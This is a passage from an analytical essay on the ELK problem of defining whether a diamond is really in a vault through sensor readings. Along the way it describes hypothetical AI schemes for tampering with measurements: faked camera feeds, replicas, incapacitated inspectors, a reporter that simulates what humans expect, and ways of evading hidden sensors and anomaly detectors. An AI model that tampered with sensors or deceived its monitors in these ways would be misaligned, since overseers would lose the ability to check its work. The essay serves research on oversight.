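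But the 16 combinations that the bound rules out include the one in which all five cameras are wrong together. The theorem assumes that coordinated tampering on that scale doesn't happen. The readings can't support that assumption, so support has to come from facts about locks, cables and who has the keys. As the paper notes for its own model, an agent without such an assumption cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which "all states are corrupt in a consistent manner".

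Using the bound in a definition would also be circular. In this model, a state is corrupt when what the agent observes there differs from the true reward. In the vault, "at most two of the five cameras are corrupt" therefore means that at most two are wrong about whether the diamond is there. If we define the diamond's presence as what a majority of the cameras show under that bound, the definition relies on the diamond's presence to state the bound, so it has the same problem as a definition based on a single camera.

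One could avoid this by stating the bound in other terms, for example that nobody has opened more than two of the five camera housings since installation. That statement doesn't mention diamonds, but it is a physical description of the sensors, so using many cameras hasn't removed the need for such a description.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest a remedy that leaves the sensors alone and weakens the search. The agent picks at random among the states that look good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are common, its average loss per step is at most about 0.06. This result depends heavily on good states being common. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, only ten protected the diamond and ten faked it, so a random choice among the plans that looked good would still pick a theft half the time.

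### Related results

Engineers who protect cars and power grids from hacked sensors use a similar bound. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) studies a linear system whose equations the engineer knows and in which an attacker can make up to s sensors read anything. The engineer can recover the system's state if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2s were removed. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half the sensors or more. The engineer needs to know only an upper bound on s.

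The number 2s comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. With five cameras and s = 2, one explanation might be that the diamond is present and cameras 1 and 2 are wrong, and another that it is absent and cameras 3 and 4 are wrong. Camera 5 is right under both explanations, but it can't show both a diamond and an empty pedestal, so its reading rules out one of them. With four cameras, both explanations could fit the readings.

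This condition is sharper than the result for reward learning because it is necessary as well as sufficient, but it also rests on more assumptions. The attacker has to use the same set of sensors throughout. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) uses an equivalent condition and assumes that the attacker can affect a sensor's measurements only by adding a false signal to them. Putting a glass copy on the pedestal adds no false signal. The cameras may all be working perfectly, but if they can't distinguish glass from diamond, their readings don't determine which one is there.

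A more recent paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), starts from the same impossibility theorem but limits the form of the corruption instead of the number of sensors it affects. It assumes that tampering adds a fixed amount to the feedback, whatever question the agent has asked. Suppose an agent can guard the diamond, which its supervisor rates at 3, or press a button, which the supervisor rates at 1 but which adds 100 to any score. Ordinary training scores the action the agent takes, so pressing the button gets 101 and guarding gets 3.

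In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks the supervisor to rate another, sampled independently. If the agent presses the button half the time, the bonus inflates half of the ratings for guarding and half of the ratings for pressing. Guarding then averages 53 and pressing 51, so guarding stays ahead by the correct margin. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one version of the method, corruption does not change the expected training update. In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard agents tampered, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did their tasks well.

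A photograph taped over a lens doesn't fit the assumption, because it replaces the picture instead of shifting every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues use a similar case, feedback overwritten with a constant, to illustrate why learning is impossible when the corruption can take any form. They also acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic kinds of corruption. So their method, like a bound on the number of bad sensors, depends on knowing something about the tampering in advance.

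### Two reasons not to rely on more sensors

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but give two reasons for not relying on them. First, the approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system carrying out a complex plan. Second, even if it happened to work, that would be "at best an empirical contingency", and they want training methods that succeed in the worst case. People who care more about likely cases than the worst one can reasonably give the second reason less weight. Experiments can partly establish how often tampering goes undetected by a given set of sensors, and benchmarks for detecting tampering serve this purpose.

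Their other reason applies even if the sensors work. If the owners need more and more instruments to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it, they are in an arms race with their own security system. The AI is searching for plans that fool them while withholding information that would let them object. Results about how many sensors the owners need don't address this problem, because they assume there is an arms race. Decoupled approval is meant to end it by removing the agent's incentive to tamper, but the proof covers only tampering that fits its assumption.

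### Keeping some sensors secret

A cleverer use of extra sensors is to train the AI to predict only some of them, while the people who label its answers also see the rest, the "held-out" sensors. When a camera the AI was trained to predict misleads and a held-out one doesn't, the labels will be right, and training should penalize the human simulator for answers that rely on the misleading camera.

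Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how this could fail. Training might produce a better human simulator that predicts the readings of *all* the sensors and gives the answer a person would reach from the complete set. It would match every label and might not take much more computation than the original. The AI might notice the hidden sensors, or guess where they are from what it knows of their owners' habits. Its guesses needn't be perfect, because when in doubt it can assume someone is watching a sensor and predict what that sensor would show. Such a reporter would give wrong answers once a plan fools the hidden sensors too.

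A commenter under the Alignment Research Center's post replied that the operators control what data the AI gets. They can leave out where they put the new sensors and train the AI on data from before the installation. He also proposed training a judge to rely on the hidden sensor above everything else, then giving the judge a constant, uneventful signal in place of that sensor's output while the AI chooses its plans. The AI would gain nothing by choosing a plan that tampers with the hidden sensor, because the judge never receives the sensor's real output.

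He called the idea half-baked, and it does seem to have a drawback. A judge that always receives an uneventful signal from the hidden sensor can't mark a plan down for what the sensor would have caught. The simpler suggestion of keeping the sensors out of the data is more promising, though an AI that knows a lot about people may expect them to hide cameras. Either way, secrecy helps with labelling and checking but not with defining "diamond", because a hidden camera has no more to do with the word's meaning than a visible one.

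### Sending someone to look

Many people will want to send someone into the room instead of relying on cameras. She can walk around the pedestal, pick the stone up, and test it in ways that nobody planned beforehand, and she doesn't need the building's network to see. People ordinarily settle such questions this way, and it is how most of us learned to talk about objects in rooms. So perhaps the standard should be that the diamond is in the room if and only if someone who inspected the room would find it there.

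"Inspect" and "find" have two readings. They can mean finding out how things are, in which case nobody can find a diamond that isn't there, just as nobody can know something false. The standard is then true, but it means only that the diamond is there if and only if someone who discovered the truth about it would discover that it was there. This is as uninformative as the earlier standard was when "working" meant "accurate".

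On the other reading, inspecting means having certain experiences, such as seeming to see a bright stone and seeming to feel its edges. This reading doesn't mention an actual diamond, so it could be informative, but a good enough replica would produce the same experiences. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in a room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. An inspector who scratched, weighed and heated the false diamond would get the same results as with a real one. A drug or a headset could also deceive her without any replica.

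Requiring her to inspect the room properly, in good light and with a clear head, brings back Lewis's problem with normal conditions. A written procedure that listed the tests and the state of the inspector would be more definite, but it would in effect specify an instrument with a person as one of its parts.

### The visitor as a sensor

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe a person who could go to the vault, check on things and write a report as one important kind of sensor. They worry most about the case where the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself.

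The comparison is fair for anyone who stays outside, because a note telling the owner that "the diamond is there" can be false for many of the same reasons as footage. The 2021 report lists ways that footage could be falsely reassuring. The data may not come from the camera, or a working camera may be pointed at a moving picture. Similarly, the note may not come from the visitor, or she may have written it in good faith about a replica. The list also includes people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons, which would make them unreliable inspectors.

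A human visitor can still be a very good sensor. She and a camera are mostly fooled by different things, so their errors are close to independent, and she can change her tests when something looks odd. In the arithmetic above, she lowers the risk from ordinary faults and from tampering that affects only the electronics, but not from tampering that also affects her.

She might ask another AI to design a test for her, such as an X-ray of the pedestal. Alignment Research Center points out that the test could itself tamper with the vault, creating alarming evidence where nothing was wrong. To avoid this, one might count a vault as suspicious only if a *short* series of actions reveals a problem, on the theory that exposing an old fake is quicker than staging a new one. In the post's counterexample, a simple tampering takes 200 steps to carry out and 10 to undo, which exposes it, but every ten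 further steps of tampering add one step to the undoing. After 2,100 steps of tampering in total, exposing it takes 200 steps, as many as staging a simple fake from scratch. With still more tampering, the tampered vault looks safer on this test than an untouched one.

### Whether seeing reaches the object itself

Some philosophers would reject the choice between the two readings of "inspect". *Disjunctivism*, which Michael Hinton introduced into recent philosophy and John McDowell and Paul Snowdon took up, is the view that seeing a thing and hallucinating it are different kinds of mental state. On this view, all they have in common is that a person may be unable to tell by introspection which one she is in. When she sees the diamond, her experience is a relation to the diamond itself, and she could not have had that experience without it.

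This gives "inspect" a third meaning. An inspector in a headset has not seen the diamond, however vivid the images, and one who handles the glass copy has seen glass and mistaken it for the diamond. So the replica and the headset are no longer counterexamples to the claim that if an inspector sees the diamond in the vault, it is there. The view may also put her in a better position to know whether the diamond is there. In the two-vaults argument, the honest and forged vaults produce exactly the same readings. A disjunctivist can deny that an inspector has the same evidence in both, because in the honest vault her evidence includes the diamond.

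Treating seeing a diamond as a relation to the diamond does not repair the definition, because we would then have to understand what it is for a diamond to be there before we could understand what it is to see one. This is not a problem for disjunctivists, who want to explain perception, not what it is for objects to exist. But the sensor standard was supposed to explain what it is for the diamond to be there in terms of what untampered sensors would show.

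Disjunctivism also doesn't help the inspector tell which vault she is in, since disjunctivists accept that she may not be able to tell seeing from hallucinating. And she can't pass on any advantage she has in the honest vault to a training procedure, because her visit becomes a "yes" label, identical to the one from a deceived inspector in the forged vault.

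## Specifying a working sensor by hardware, function or reliability

Some of the earlier repairs ended in a physical description of the instruments, such as camera housings that nobody has opened or an inspector who follows a written list of tests. One could start from such a description instead. An engineer would define a working sensor without mentioning diamonds, so the standard would no longer be empty in the way it was when "working" meant "accurate". She might describe how the sensor is built, what it is for, or how regularly its readings match the facts.

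### Matching a blueprint

Under the hardware definition, a sensor works if and only if it matches its blueprint and nothing has altered the data on the way to the screen. The blueprint for the vault's camera might require a clear lens, a certain position on the wall and an unbroken cable. Someone could check a camera against this blueprint without knowing anything about diamonds. The definition gives the right result for the taped lens, because a camera with a clear lens in that position would have shown an empty pedestal.

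Colour measurement is the best precedent for spelling out the "normal conditions" that phenomenalists could not explain. People who match paints and fabrics need such conditions because a red cloth looks different at noon and under a lamp. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) replaced "normal light" with tables for standard illuminants. D65 represents average daylight, and D50 represents a yellower daylight of about 5,000 kelvin. An older version of the standard, ISO/CIE (1999), puts D65 at about 6,500 kelvin and illuminant A, which represents a household tungsten lamp, at about 2,856 kelvin. These temperatures only summarise the tables, which give the light's relative power at one-nanometre intervals.

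CIE (2004) specifies the viewing conditions in the same way. It lists the permitted arrangements of lamp and instrument, such as light falling at 45° with the instrument pointed straight down. It also recommends two "standard observers", from 1931 and 1964, which are tables representing the response of an average eye. To compute a colour, one multiplies the power of the light at each wavelength by the fraction the surface reflects and by the observer's response, then adds up the results. Doing this for each of the three response curves gives three numbers. The word "red" appears in none of the tables, so this method answers Chisholm for anyone who is allowed to use physical terms, as the sensor standard is.

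The ISO/CIE (2022) version of the standard defines the illuminants separately from its discussion of the physical lamps used to realise them. A laboratory can therefore know exactly what D65 is and still be unsure whether its lamp is close enough. The CIE acknowledges that real daylight varies with season, hour and place, but recommends D65 until more is known about these variations. This does no harm, because each colour measurement applies only to the illuminant used, so two cloths can correctly be found to match under D65 and differ under illuminant A.

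The owner of a vault can't accept that kind of answer, because she can't tell from "There is a diamond relative to camera B but not relative to camera C" whether the diamond is still there. Colour scientists can stop adding conditions once they agree on a list, but agreement isn't enough for her because the agreed list could still be wrong.

It is hard to see how the owner could finish her specification of a working camera. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and, without touching the camera, puts a photograph of the diamond in front of it. The lens is clear, the cable is intact, and the screen shows a diamond. The owner adds a line requiring that only air be between the lens and the pedestal, and the next thief leaves a glass copy on the pedestal. No line about lenses or air excludes the copy. A line ruling out anything on the pedestal that merely looks like a diamond would exclude it, but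 that line mentions the diamond.

She could specify a better instrument. A heat probe distinguishes diamond from glass, but moissanite, a silicon carbide gem, conducts heat well enough to pass many such probes. She might eventually ask for an instrument that responds only to carbon atoms arranged in diamond's lattice. That specification would be correct, but it contains a physical definition of diamond, and anyone with that definition can say what it means for a diamond to be in the room without mentioning sensors.

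In a comment under the contest announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant named Curiel suggested covering the diamond itself with tamper-resistant chips. One might break under strong vibration, and others might keep confirming that nothing has come within 10 cm or that the weight on the pedestal hasn't changed. The chips don't have to recognise a diamond, only register any disturbance since everyone agreed that one was there. This could be a good way to check on a diamond, but it relies on people having known what they were agreeing about. It also needs chips that an AI cannot fool, which Curiel assumes without explaining how to get them.

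### Signed photographs

Cryptography can do much to protect the intact data path, the other half of the hardware definition. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes specifications for attaching signed records to images. The camera holds a secret key and uses it to sign the image along with some statements about it, which in Nikon's manual include the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. According to C2PA, the signature lets a recipient verify who signed and that nobody has since changed the statements or the image.

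If the vault's camera signs its footage, the guard can detect false footage that a thief splices into the cable, provided that the thief doesn't have the signing key. The guard needs only the file and the camera's certificate to check the signature.

A signature doesn't show what was in front of the lens, since a camera pointed at a good print of a diamond will produce a validly signed picture of the print. C2PA credentials establish that the recorded information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a list of trusted parties. C2PA's explainer states that they do not show whether the information is "true".

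Nikon's Z6III camera showed a different weakness in 2025. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) announced new firmware for the camera, including a service for signing photographs. On 4 September it confirmed a technical issue in the part that records provenance, according to its email to users, reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The company suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) noted that Nikon's first notice did not name the fault. A photographer had found that the camera would sign images it should not have signed. According to heise online's *Photo news*, some checking sites still accepted such images afterwards.

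The fault was in the firmware as Nikon released it, so a camera could have had it while matching its blueprint exactly. One could instead treat the C2PA specification as the true blueprint and say that Nikon's firmware departed from it. C2PA (2025) separates its specifications from the products that implement them. But a specification can also contain mistakes, and calling something in it a mistake means comparing it with what the specification's writers wanted the device to do.

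### Doing what it is for

Perhaps, then, a sensor works if and only if it does what it is for. Under this definition, the faulty signing camera does not work, even if it matches its blueprint. The definition also covers cameras, scales and heat probes without a separate blueprint for each.

Philosophers have tried to explain what a thing is *for* without appealing to anyone's intentions, mostly to explain how thoughts can be about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her mental state meant whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and she could never be mistaken. One remedy is to pick out the situations in which only the right things can cause the state. The sensor standard uses the word "working" in the same way, to pick out the situations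 in which only a real diamond can make a diamond appear on the screen.

In 1991, Karen Neander defined the function of an organism's part as whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and thereby caused selection of the genes behind it. Function in this sense depends on history, so a thing can have a function it can't perform. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because that is what earlier glands did.

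Ruth Millikan's theory also covers learning and the copying of practices, and allows a new item to get its function from whatever produced it. She calls a way of performing a function *Normal* if earlier items performed it that way on the occasions that explain why the kind survived. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The splash means danger because a match between splashes and danger explains how diving helped earlier beavers. Splashes only had to match danger often enough for the benefit of diving to outweigh the harm of false alarms.

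On this approach, a working camera would be one that operates as earlier cameras did on the occasions that led people to keep making them. On those occasions, light travelled from the scene through a clear lens, and the picture varied with the scene. Those cameras filmed weddings and car parks as well as jewels, so the description needn't mention diamonds. A camera with a lens fogged by a factory error rightly fails to meet the description, even if the blueprint contains the same error.

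The photograph in front of the lens is a harder case. Fred Dretske raised the difficulty in 1986 with marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to the oxygen-free mud they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. The magnets have malfunctioned if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The bacteria's ancestors found the mud by following the field, so natural selection seems to support both descriptions equally.

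A camera's function could likewise be to record the light that reaches its lens or to show what is in the room. If its function is to record light, a camera that films the photograph is working perfectly, and the standard wrongly implies that a stolen diamond is still on the pedestal. If its function is to show what is in the room, the camera is failing, and the standard avoids this error. But a working camera is then defined as one that shows what is in the room, including whether there is a diamond.

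The definition is still circular, though less directly, if a defender states the sensor's function generally, as showing "what is in the room", and says that people can learn what this means from cups and chairs. A person who knows what it is for a thing to be in a room, and what a diamond is, already knows what it is for a diamond to be in a room.

We can choose between the descriptions by asking, as Millikan does, what must be true for the users of a signal to benefit from it. A frog benefits from snapping at a fly only if it gets food, so its visual signal is about food rather than the light on its retina. Likewise, guards benefit from relying on the footage only when the diamond is really there, so the footage is about the diamond. This is a plausible account of what footage is about, but it assumes that there are facts about flies and diamonds. That assumption is fine in a theory of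 representation, but it means the account can't be used to define those facts.

Robert Cummins rejected the appeal to history. He held that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the system that someone is analysing. The camera's function is to reveal a loss if the vault is analysed as a system for protecting a diamond, but if it is analysed as a system for producing footage that the judges approve, a taped photograph serves that purpose well. Paul Davies went further and argued that biology does not need a natural notion of malfunction. If he is right, there may be no natural distinction between working and broken cameras for the standard to use.

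The vault adds to the problems of the historical accounts, because the AI's search is a kind of selection. Some philosophers hold that *recent* selection fixes a thing's function, which is why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. Suppose the AI redesigns the vault's cameras for ten years and keeps the designs whose footage people like. On the recent-selection view, those cameras are for producing footage that people like, so a camera that hides a theft to produce such footage is working properly.

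The owner will reply that her purposes matter, not the AI's search. Philosophers who use functions to explain minds can't appeal to purposes, since purposes already involve minds, but she can, because she isn't trying to explain minds. But she wants a camera that shows whether the diamond is there, and she couldn't want this without understanding what it means for the diamond to be there.

### A reliable channel

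A sensor might instead count as working because of how its readings vary with the facts, whatever anyone wants from it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

Prob(s is F given r and k) = 1, but Prob(s is F given k alone) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certainly some.

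He had several reasons for requiring certainty. A person who draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know, before looking, that it is red. Small chances of error also add up along a chain. If each of ten links between lens and screen works correctly 99% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten work correctly only about 90% of the time.

But a fuel gauge's spring could break, the resistance of its wires could change, and a prankster could interfere. Dretske answers that any calculation of what information a signal carries has to hold some conditions fixed. He calls these *channel conditions* and gives departures from them a probability of zero. They therefore contribute no new information, so a driver who reads the gauge learns about the fuel but nothing about the spring.

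On this account a sensor works if and only if its channel conditions hold. This improves on the blueprint by allowing harmless changes. If a guard paints the camera's housing green, the camera no longer matches its blueprint, but the housing's colour does not affect the picture and so is not a channel condition. The taped lens still counts as a failure.

To apply the definition, we have to know which conditions belong to the channel. Identifying them as the conditions under which the picture varies with the diamond's presence brings the diamond back into the definition, while listing them only produces a shorter blueprint. Dretske admits an "arbitrary or pragmatic element" in the choice. This is acceptable for his purposes, because he is explaining knowledge and information and takes the facts they concern for granted.

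The prankster is a bigger problem for the vault than for the car. Dretske wrote that no signal can rule out the possibility that a deceptive demon or a freak accident produced it. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, quotes this and argues that it conflicts with Dretske's own definition. Applied to the vault, the argument is that if the diamond is on the pedestal, the screen is not showing a photograph that hides its theft. So if the footage makes the diamond's presence certain, it also makes it certain that there is no such trick. If the trick had any chance beforehand, the footage would carry the information that it hadn't happened, which footage can't do.

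A defender can say that the trick had zero probability beforehand, because its absence is a channel condition. This is reasonable for an ordinary fuel gauge, but in the vault it means assuming that nobody has tampered, which is what the guard wants to find out. If she gives tampering even a small probability, then by Dretske's definition the footage no longer carries the information that the diamond is there.

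### When tampering is common

Whether a possibility is remote enough to ignore can depend on local circumstances. *Transferring Knowledge* (Graham, 2000) gives the example of animal tracks in snow. Ordinarily, tracks of a certain shape carry the information that quail are nearby. Once students start making false quail tracks, tracks of that shape carry only the information that there are quail *or* pranksters in the woods, even when a real quail made them.

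In a city where forged feeds are common, the picture from a camera that nobody has touched would also carry only the information "diamond or forgery", even though nothing about the camera or the vault had changed. This may correctly describe what a guard can know, but it is a strange account of whether the camera works, since an engineer who took the camera apart would find nothing wrong.

Patrick Suppes, and later Scarantino in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, objected that Dretske's demand for certainty is too strict. Dretske treated intact wires as a channel condition for a doorbell, but children who ring and run away are too common to exclude, so a ring never makes it certain that there is a visitor. Scarantino proposes that a signal carries information about anything whose probability it changes, and measures the amount by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability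 to the old.

In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a diamond on screen raises the probability that the diamond is safe from 1% to 50%, so it carries

log₂(0.50/0.01) ≈ 5.6 bits

of information in favour of safety. But it raises the probability of the taped photograph from 1% to 50% as well, and so carries another 5.6 bits in favour of that. This is an accurate description of the evidence. It doesn't provide a point at which a camera stops working.

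A simpler, statistical proposal defines a working camera as one that is physically like most cameras of its type. It applies the view of some philosophers of biology, including Christopher Boorse, that abnormal functioning is just untypical functioning. If five cameras out of 1,000 have tape over their lenses, the definition correctly counts those five as faulty without mentioning a camera's purpose or a diamond.

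Suppose an AI tapes 600 of the 1,000 cameras. Taped cameras are then typical, so under this standard they count as working and the 400 clear ones count as faulty. A camera can go from working to faulty because of what happened to cameras in other buildings. The photograph over the lens would also count as a genuine view of the pedestal.

One repair is to fix the comparison group at a time before the AI had access to any camera. This solves the problem of the 600, but new instruments would have no comparison group, and an improved lens would count as faulty because it differs from earlier ones. The group could instead be chosen by a better criterion than date. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* assumes a restricted set of cases in which the overseers understand the actions and their effects well enough to avoid tampering. The normal cases would then be the ones the overseers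 understand this well, even if they were a small minority.

### Locating the blueprint in the predictor

An engineer can avoid a circular definition by specifying a working sensor only in terms of lenses, cables, keys and air. But her list leaves out some forgeries, and its terms are still human ones, which the predictor may not share. If the blueprint has forty entries, we have to ask about each of them instead of about the diamond.

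A human simulator can get each of those wrong too. It will say the lens is clear, when asked, whenever the footage shows a sharp picture of a diamond, because a person watching would say so.

Some entries may be easier than others. A signature check is arithmetic on a file, so people can run it without looking inside the predictor. But it shows only that someone used the key, and whether the key has stayed inside the camera is again a fact about the building. In the 2021 report's example, the predictor has a variable for every point in space, so checking that there is only air between the lens and the pedestal would also be fairly simple, but so would checking for the diamond itself.

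If the predictor's variables are less familiar, the owner must choose how long to make her list. She can keep only the few entries she can locate in the predictor, but then more forgeries will meet her definition of a genuine view. Or she can add an entry for each forgery she thinks of, but then she will have to locate those entries too.

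## Comparing a reading with its normal causes

The owner of the vault could point to a working camera instead of describing one. She might choose last month's footage, from a time when she knew the diamond was on the pedestal and nobody had touched the equipment. She could then say that a camera is working now if its picture comes about in the same way as the pictures did then, without having to list lenses, cables and forgeries. These past cases are a *trusted set*, cases in which people are confident that the sensors worked.

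### Different histories behind the same picture

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues describe this idea in an appendix on "narrow" elicitation, which means getting answers only to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. Its example is footage of healthy people rather than of a diamond. A viewer's simple explanation is that the AI looked after these people, they went on with their lives, and the sensors recorded it. But the same footage could have other causes. Besides the false data, moving pictures and controlled neurons mentioned earlier, the appendix lists failed photodetectors, automata that look human, and actors who have learned to look happy.

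An engineer who inspected the camera would find nothing wrong with it in the cases of the automata, the actors and the controlled neurons. Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes a real, small-scale example in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball.

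According to the appendix, all these histories break the normal causal structure of the world, and the footage looks normal only because somebody did extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their ordinary business, someone must have arranged that.

The appendix also gives an example in which, at 7:05, someone replaces the chair a person was sitting on with an identical one. The AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, so it may have no variable for a chair. But the chair at 7:06 looks the same because someone chose a matching one, whereas normally it would look the same because nothing had happened to it. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to distinguish these two cases. They don't require it to explain the swap, and would even accept the answer that the resemblance came about by chance, as long as the AI doesn't give the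 normal explanation.

This would make ontology mismatch less of a problem, because people could ask whether a familiar appearance has its usual cause without first finding "chair" among the predictor's variables. It might work even for a mistaken concept. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would want it to say that miasma was not present.

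They admit that this is informal. They use the idea to decide, case by case, whether an AI has hidden something that matters, and they argue that their research can proceed without exact definitions. A detector can't rely on that kind of judgement, so it needs a procedure for comparing causes.

### Explaining why the sensors agree

The Alignment Research Center later made this its main approach. In the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano describes work with Mark Xu on flagging cases where a model produces a familiar output for an unfamiliar reason. The procedure for the vault is roughly as follows.

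1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen and the diamond really does stay in the vault.
2. Note what is special about those forecasts. Millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, cameras at different angles agree about it, and it looks the same from one frame to the next.
3. Find an explanation, which Christiano calls π, of how the predictor's computation produces this pattern.
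4. Take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts a diamond on screen, and check whether π accounts for that forecast.
5. If π does not account for it, flag the plan.

The explanation π has to show how the predictor's own parameters and inputs lead to the forecast. It isn't enough to note that the predictor learned from real footage and that real footage looks like that. If the predictor treats objects as basic, π may be that objects stay where they are unless something moves them. If it simulates physics, π may be that a stable arrangement of atoms reflects light the same way in every frame.

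If someone tapes a photograph over the lens, light from those atoms no longer reaches the camera, so π does not account for the picture. If a robber swaps the diamond for a glass copy between two frames, the picture stays the same because she matched the copy to the original, not because the arrangement of atoms was stable. The detector can flag either plan without a description of tape or glass. This is an advantage over a blueprint, which needs a new line for each kind of forgery.

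Christiano argues that replacing a diamond with a copy would be an anomaly even if every atom were in the right place. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances can't shift its atoms, but here someone engineered a huge disturbance to leave everything looking the same. Treating the swap as an anomaly is right if the owner wants to know whether anybody took her diamond, but wrong if the question is whether there is *a* diamond in the room, because a perfect copy of a diamond is a diamond. Christiano suggests that one might define "not stealing the diamond" as keeping it on camera for the normal reason, but adds that he does not ultimately care about the semantics.

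The procedure also applies only when the sensors show a diamond. If someone paints the lens black and leaves the diamond alone, the screen shows no diamond to explain, so the comparison can't establish where the diamond is. The sensor standard was at least meant to cover this case, since it defines a true report by what a working camera would have shown.

### Tampering inside the trusted set

The owner may be wrong about some of her trusted cases. Even if she is right about all of them, the predictor may have given tampering some probability in those cases. A complete explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering, and the detector would treat tampering as one of the normal ways for a diamond to appear on screen.

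Christiano's remedy is to allow for a small amount of it. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people who chose the trusted set carefully may be confident that the bad ones account for at most a small share ε of the appearances. A collection S of reasons then counts as "plausibly good" if it accounts for all but that share:

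sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N).

Given a new plan, the detector looks for the plausibly good collection that explains the least of the diamond's appearance. If that collection fails to explain the appearance, the detector rejects the plan.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in every trusted case, for these reasons:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
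| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The locks stop a thief | 6% |
| A guard stops a thief | 3.7% |
| Tampering that nobody noticed | 0.3% |

With ε at 1%, a plausibly good collection can leave out the tampering but none of the other reasons, so the detector rejects tampering and accepts the rest. With ε at 0.1%, no plausibly good collection can leave out the tampering, so the detector accepts it as normal. With ε at 5%, a collection can leave out the guard as well, so the detector also rejects plans in which a guard catches a thief. In this example, ε has to be at least 0.3% and less than 3.7%. The owner can't work out those limits from the footage, because she would have to measure tampering that nobody noticed.

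There may be no suitable value of ε. Christiano imagines a predictor with a billion equally important reasons for expecting objects to stay put, and an ε of one in a billion. The detector can't distinguish any one of those reasons from tampering. He regards this kind of false alarm as mild and manageable. He also warns that the method works only if choosing a collection of reasons is like choosing terms from a sum. Picking individual cases instead would let one tailor a "reason" to any new plan.

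### Harmless surprises

Christiano considers another kind of false alarm more serious. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and the AI then thinks of an ingenious way to trap a robber. The diamond stays safe, but for a new reason, so the detector might flag the trap as readily as a faked feed.

In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, we want things to happen for unusual reasons. This is a strong objection, because the owner installed the AI to find defences that people would not have thought of. Christiano replied that an AI can still do much that people can't, even if the basic mechanism that keeps the diamond on camera has to stay the same. He said it might be enough in some other uses of anomaly detection to flag every novelty for someone to investigate, but he agreed that the vault requires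 a better method.

His suggestion uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes, or if the AI traps a robber, the diamond is safe, and this makes both sensors read normally. A robber who fakes the readings has to affect the camera and the plate separately. So the detector should explain why the two normal readings occur together, by looking for the earliest point where their causal histories meet. In the trusted cases, that point is the diamond's being safe. The readings also trace back to that point when the AI uses a new defence, but not when someone tampers with the sensors.

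The readings can be correlated only if the trusted cases include some in which the diamond was lost. The choice of sensors also matters. With a glass copy of the right weight, the camera and plate readings still share a cause, a single object on the pedestal, just as they do with the real diamond. To catch the copy, the detector would have to check how the object got there or use a third sensor, such as a heat probe. Christiano wrote that the approach depended on details of explanation that the Center had not yet worked out, and that the Center had mostly set the idea aside until it did.

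*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a similar idea to sort unusual data points into measurement errors and changes in mechanism, which it treats as different interventions on a causal graph. If a value is unusual but the variables that depend on it respond to it as usual, the value is probably real and whatever produces it has changed. In the vault, if the pressure plate reads zero and a separate alarm that responds to the weight on the pedestal goes off, the diamond is probably gone. If the alarm stays silent, the plate is more likely to be at fault. Coordinated tampering with the plate and the alarm could defeat this test.

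### When two mechanisms count as the same

Whether two pictures came about "in the same way" depends on how much detail we use to describe their causes. In enough detail, no two pictures come about in the same way, because different photons make them. A very coarse description would treat a diamond and a photograph of one alike, since both appear on screen because light entered the lens. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raised the same difficulty for functions, since natural selection was consistent with two descriptions of what their magnets were for.

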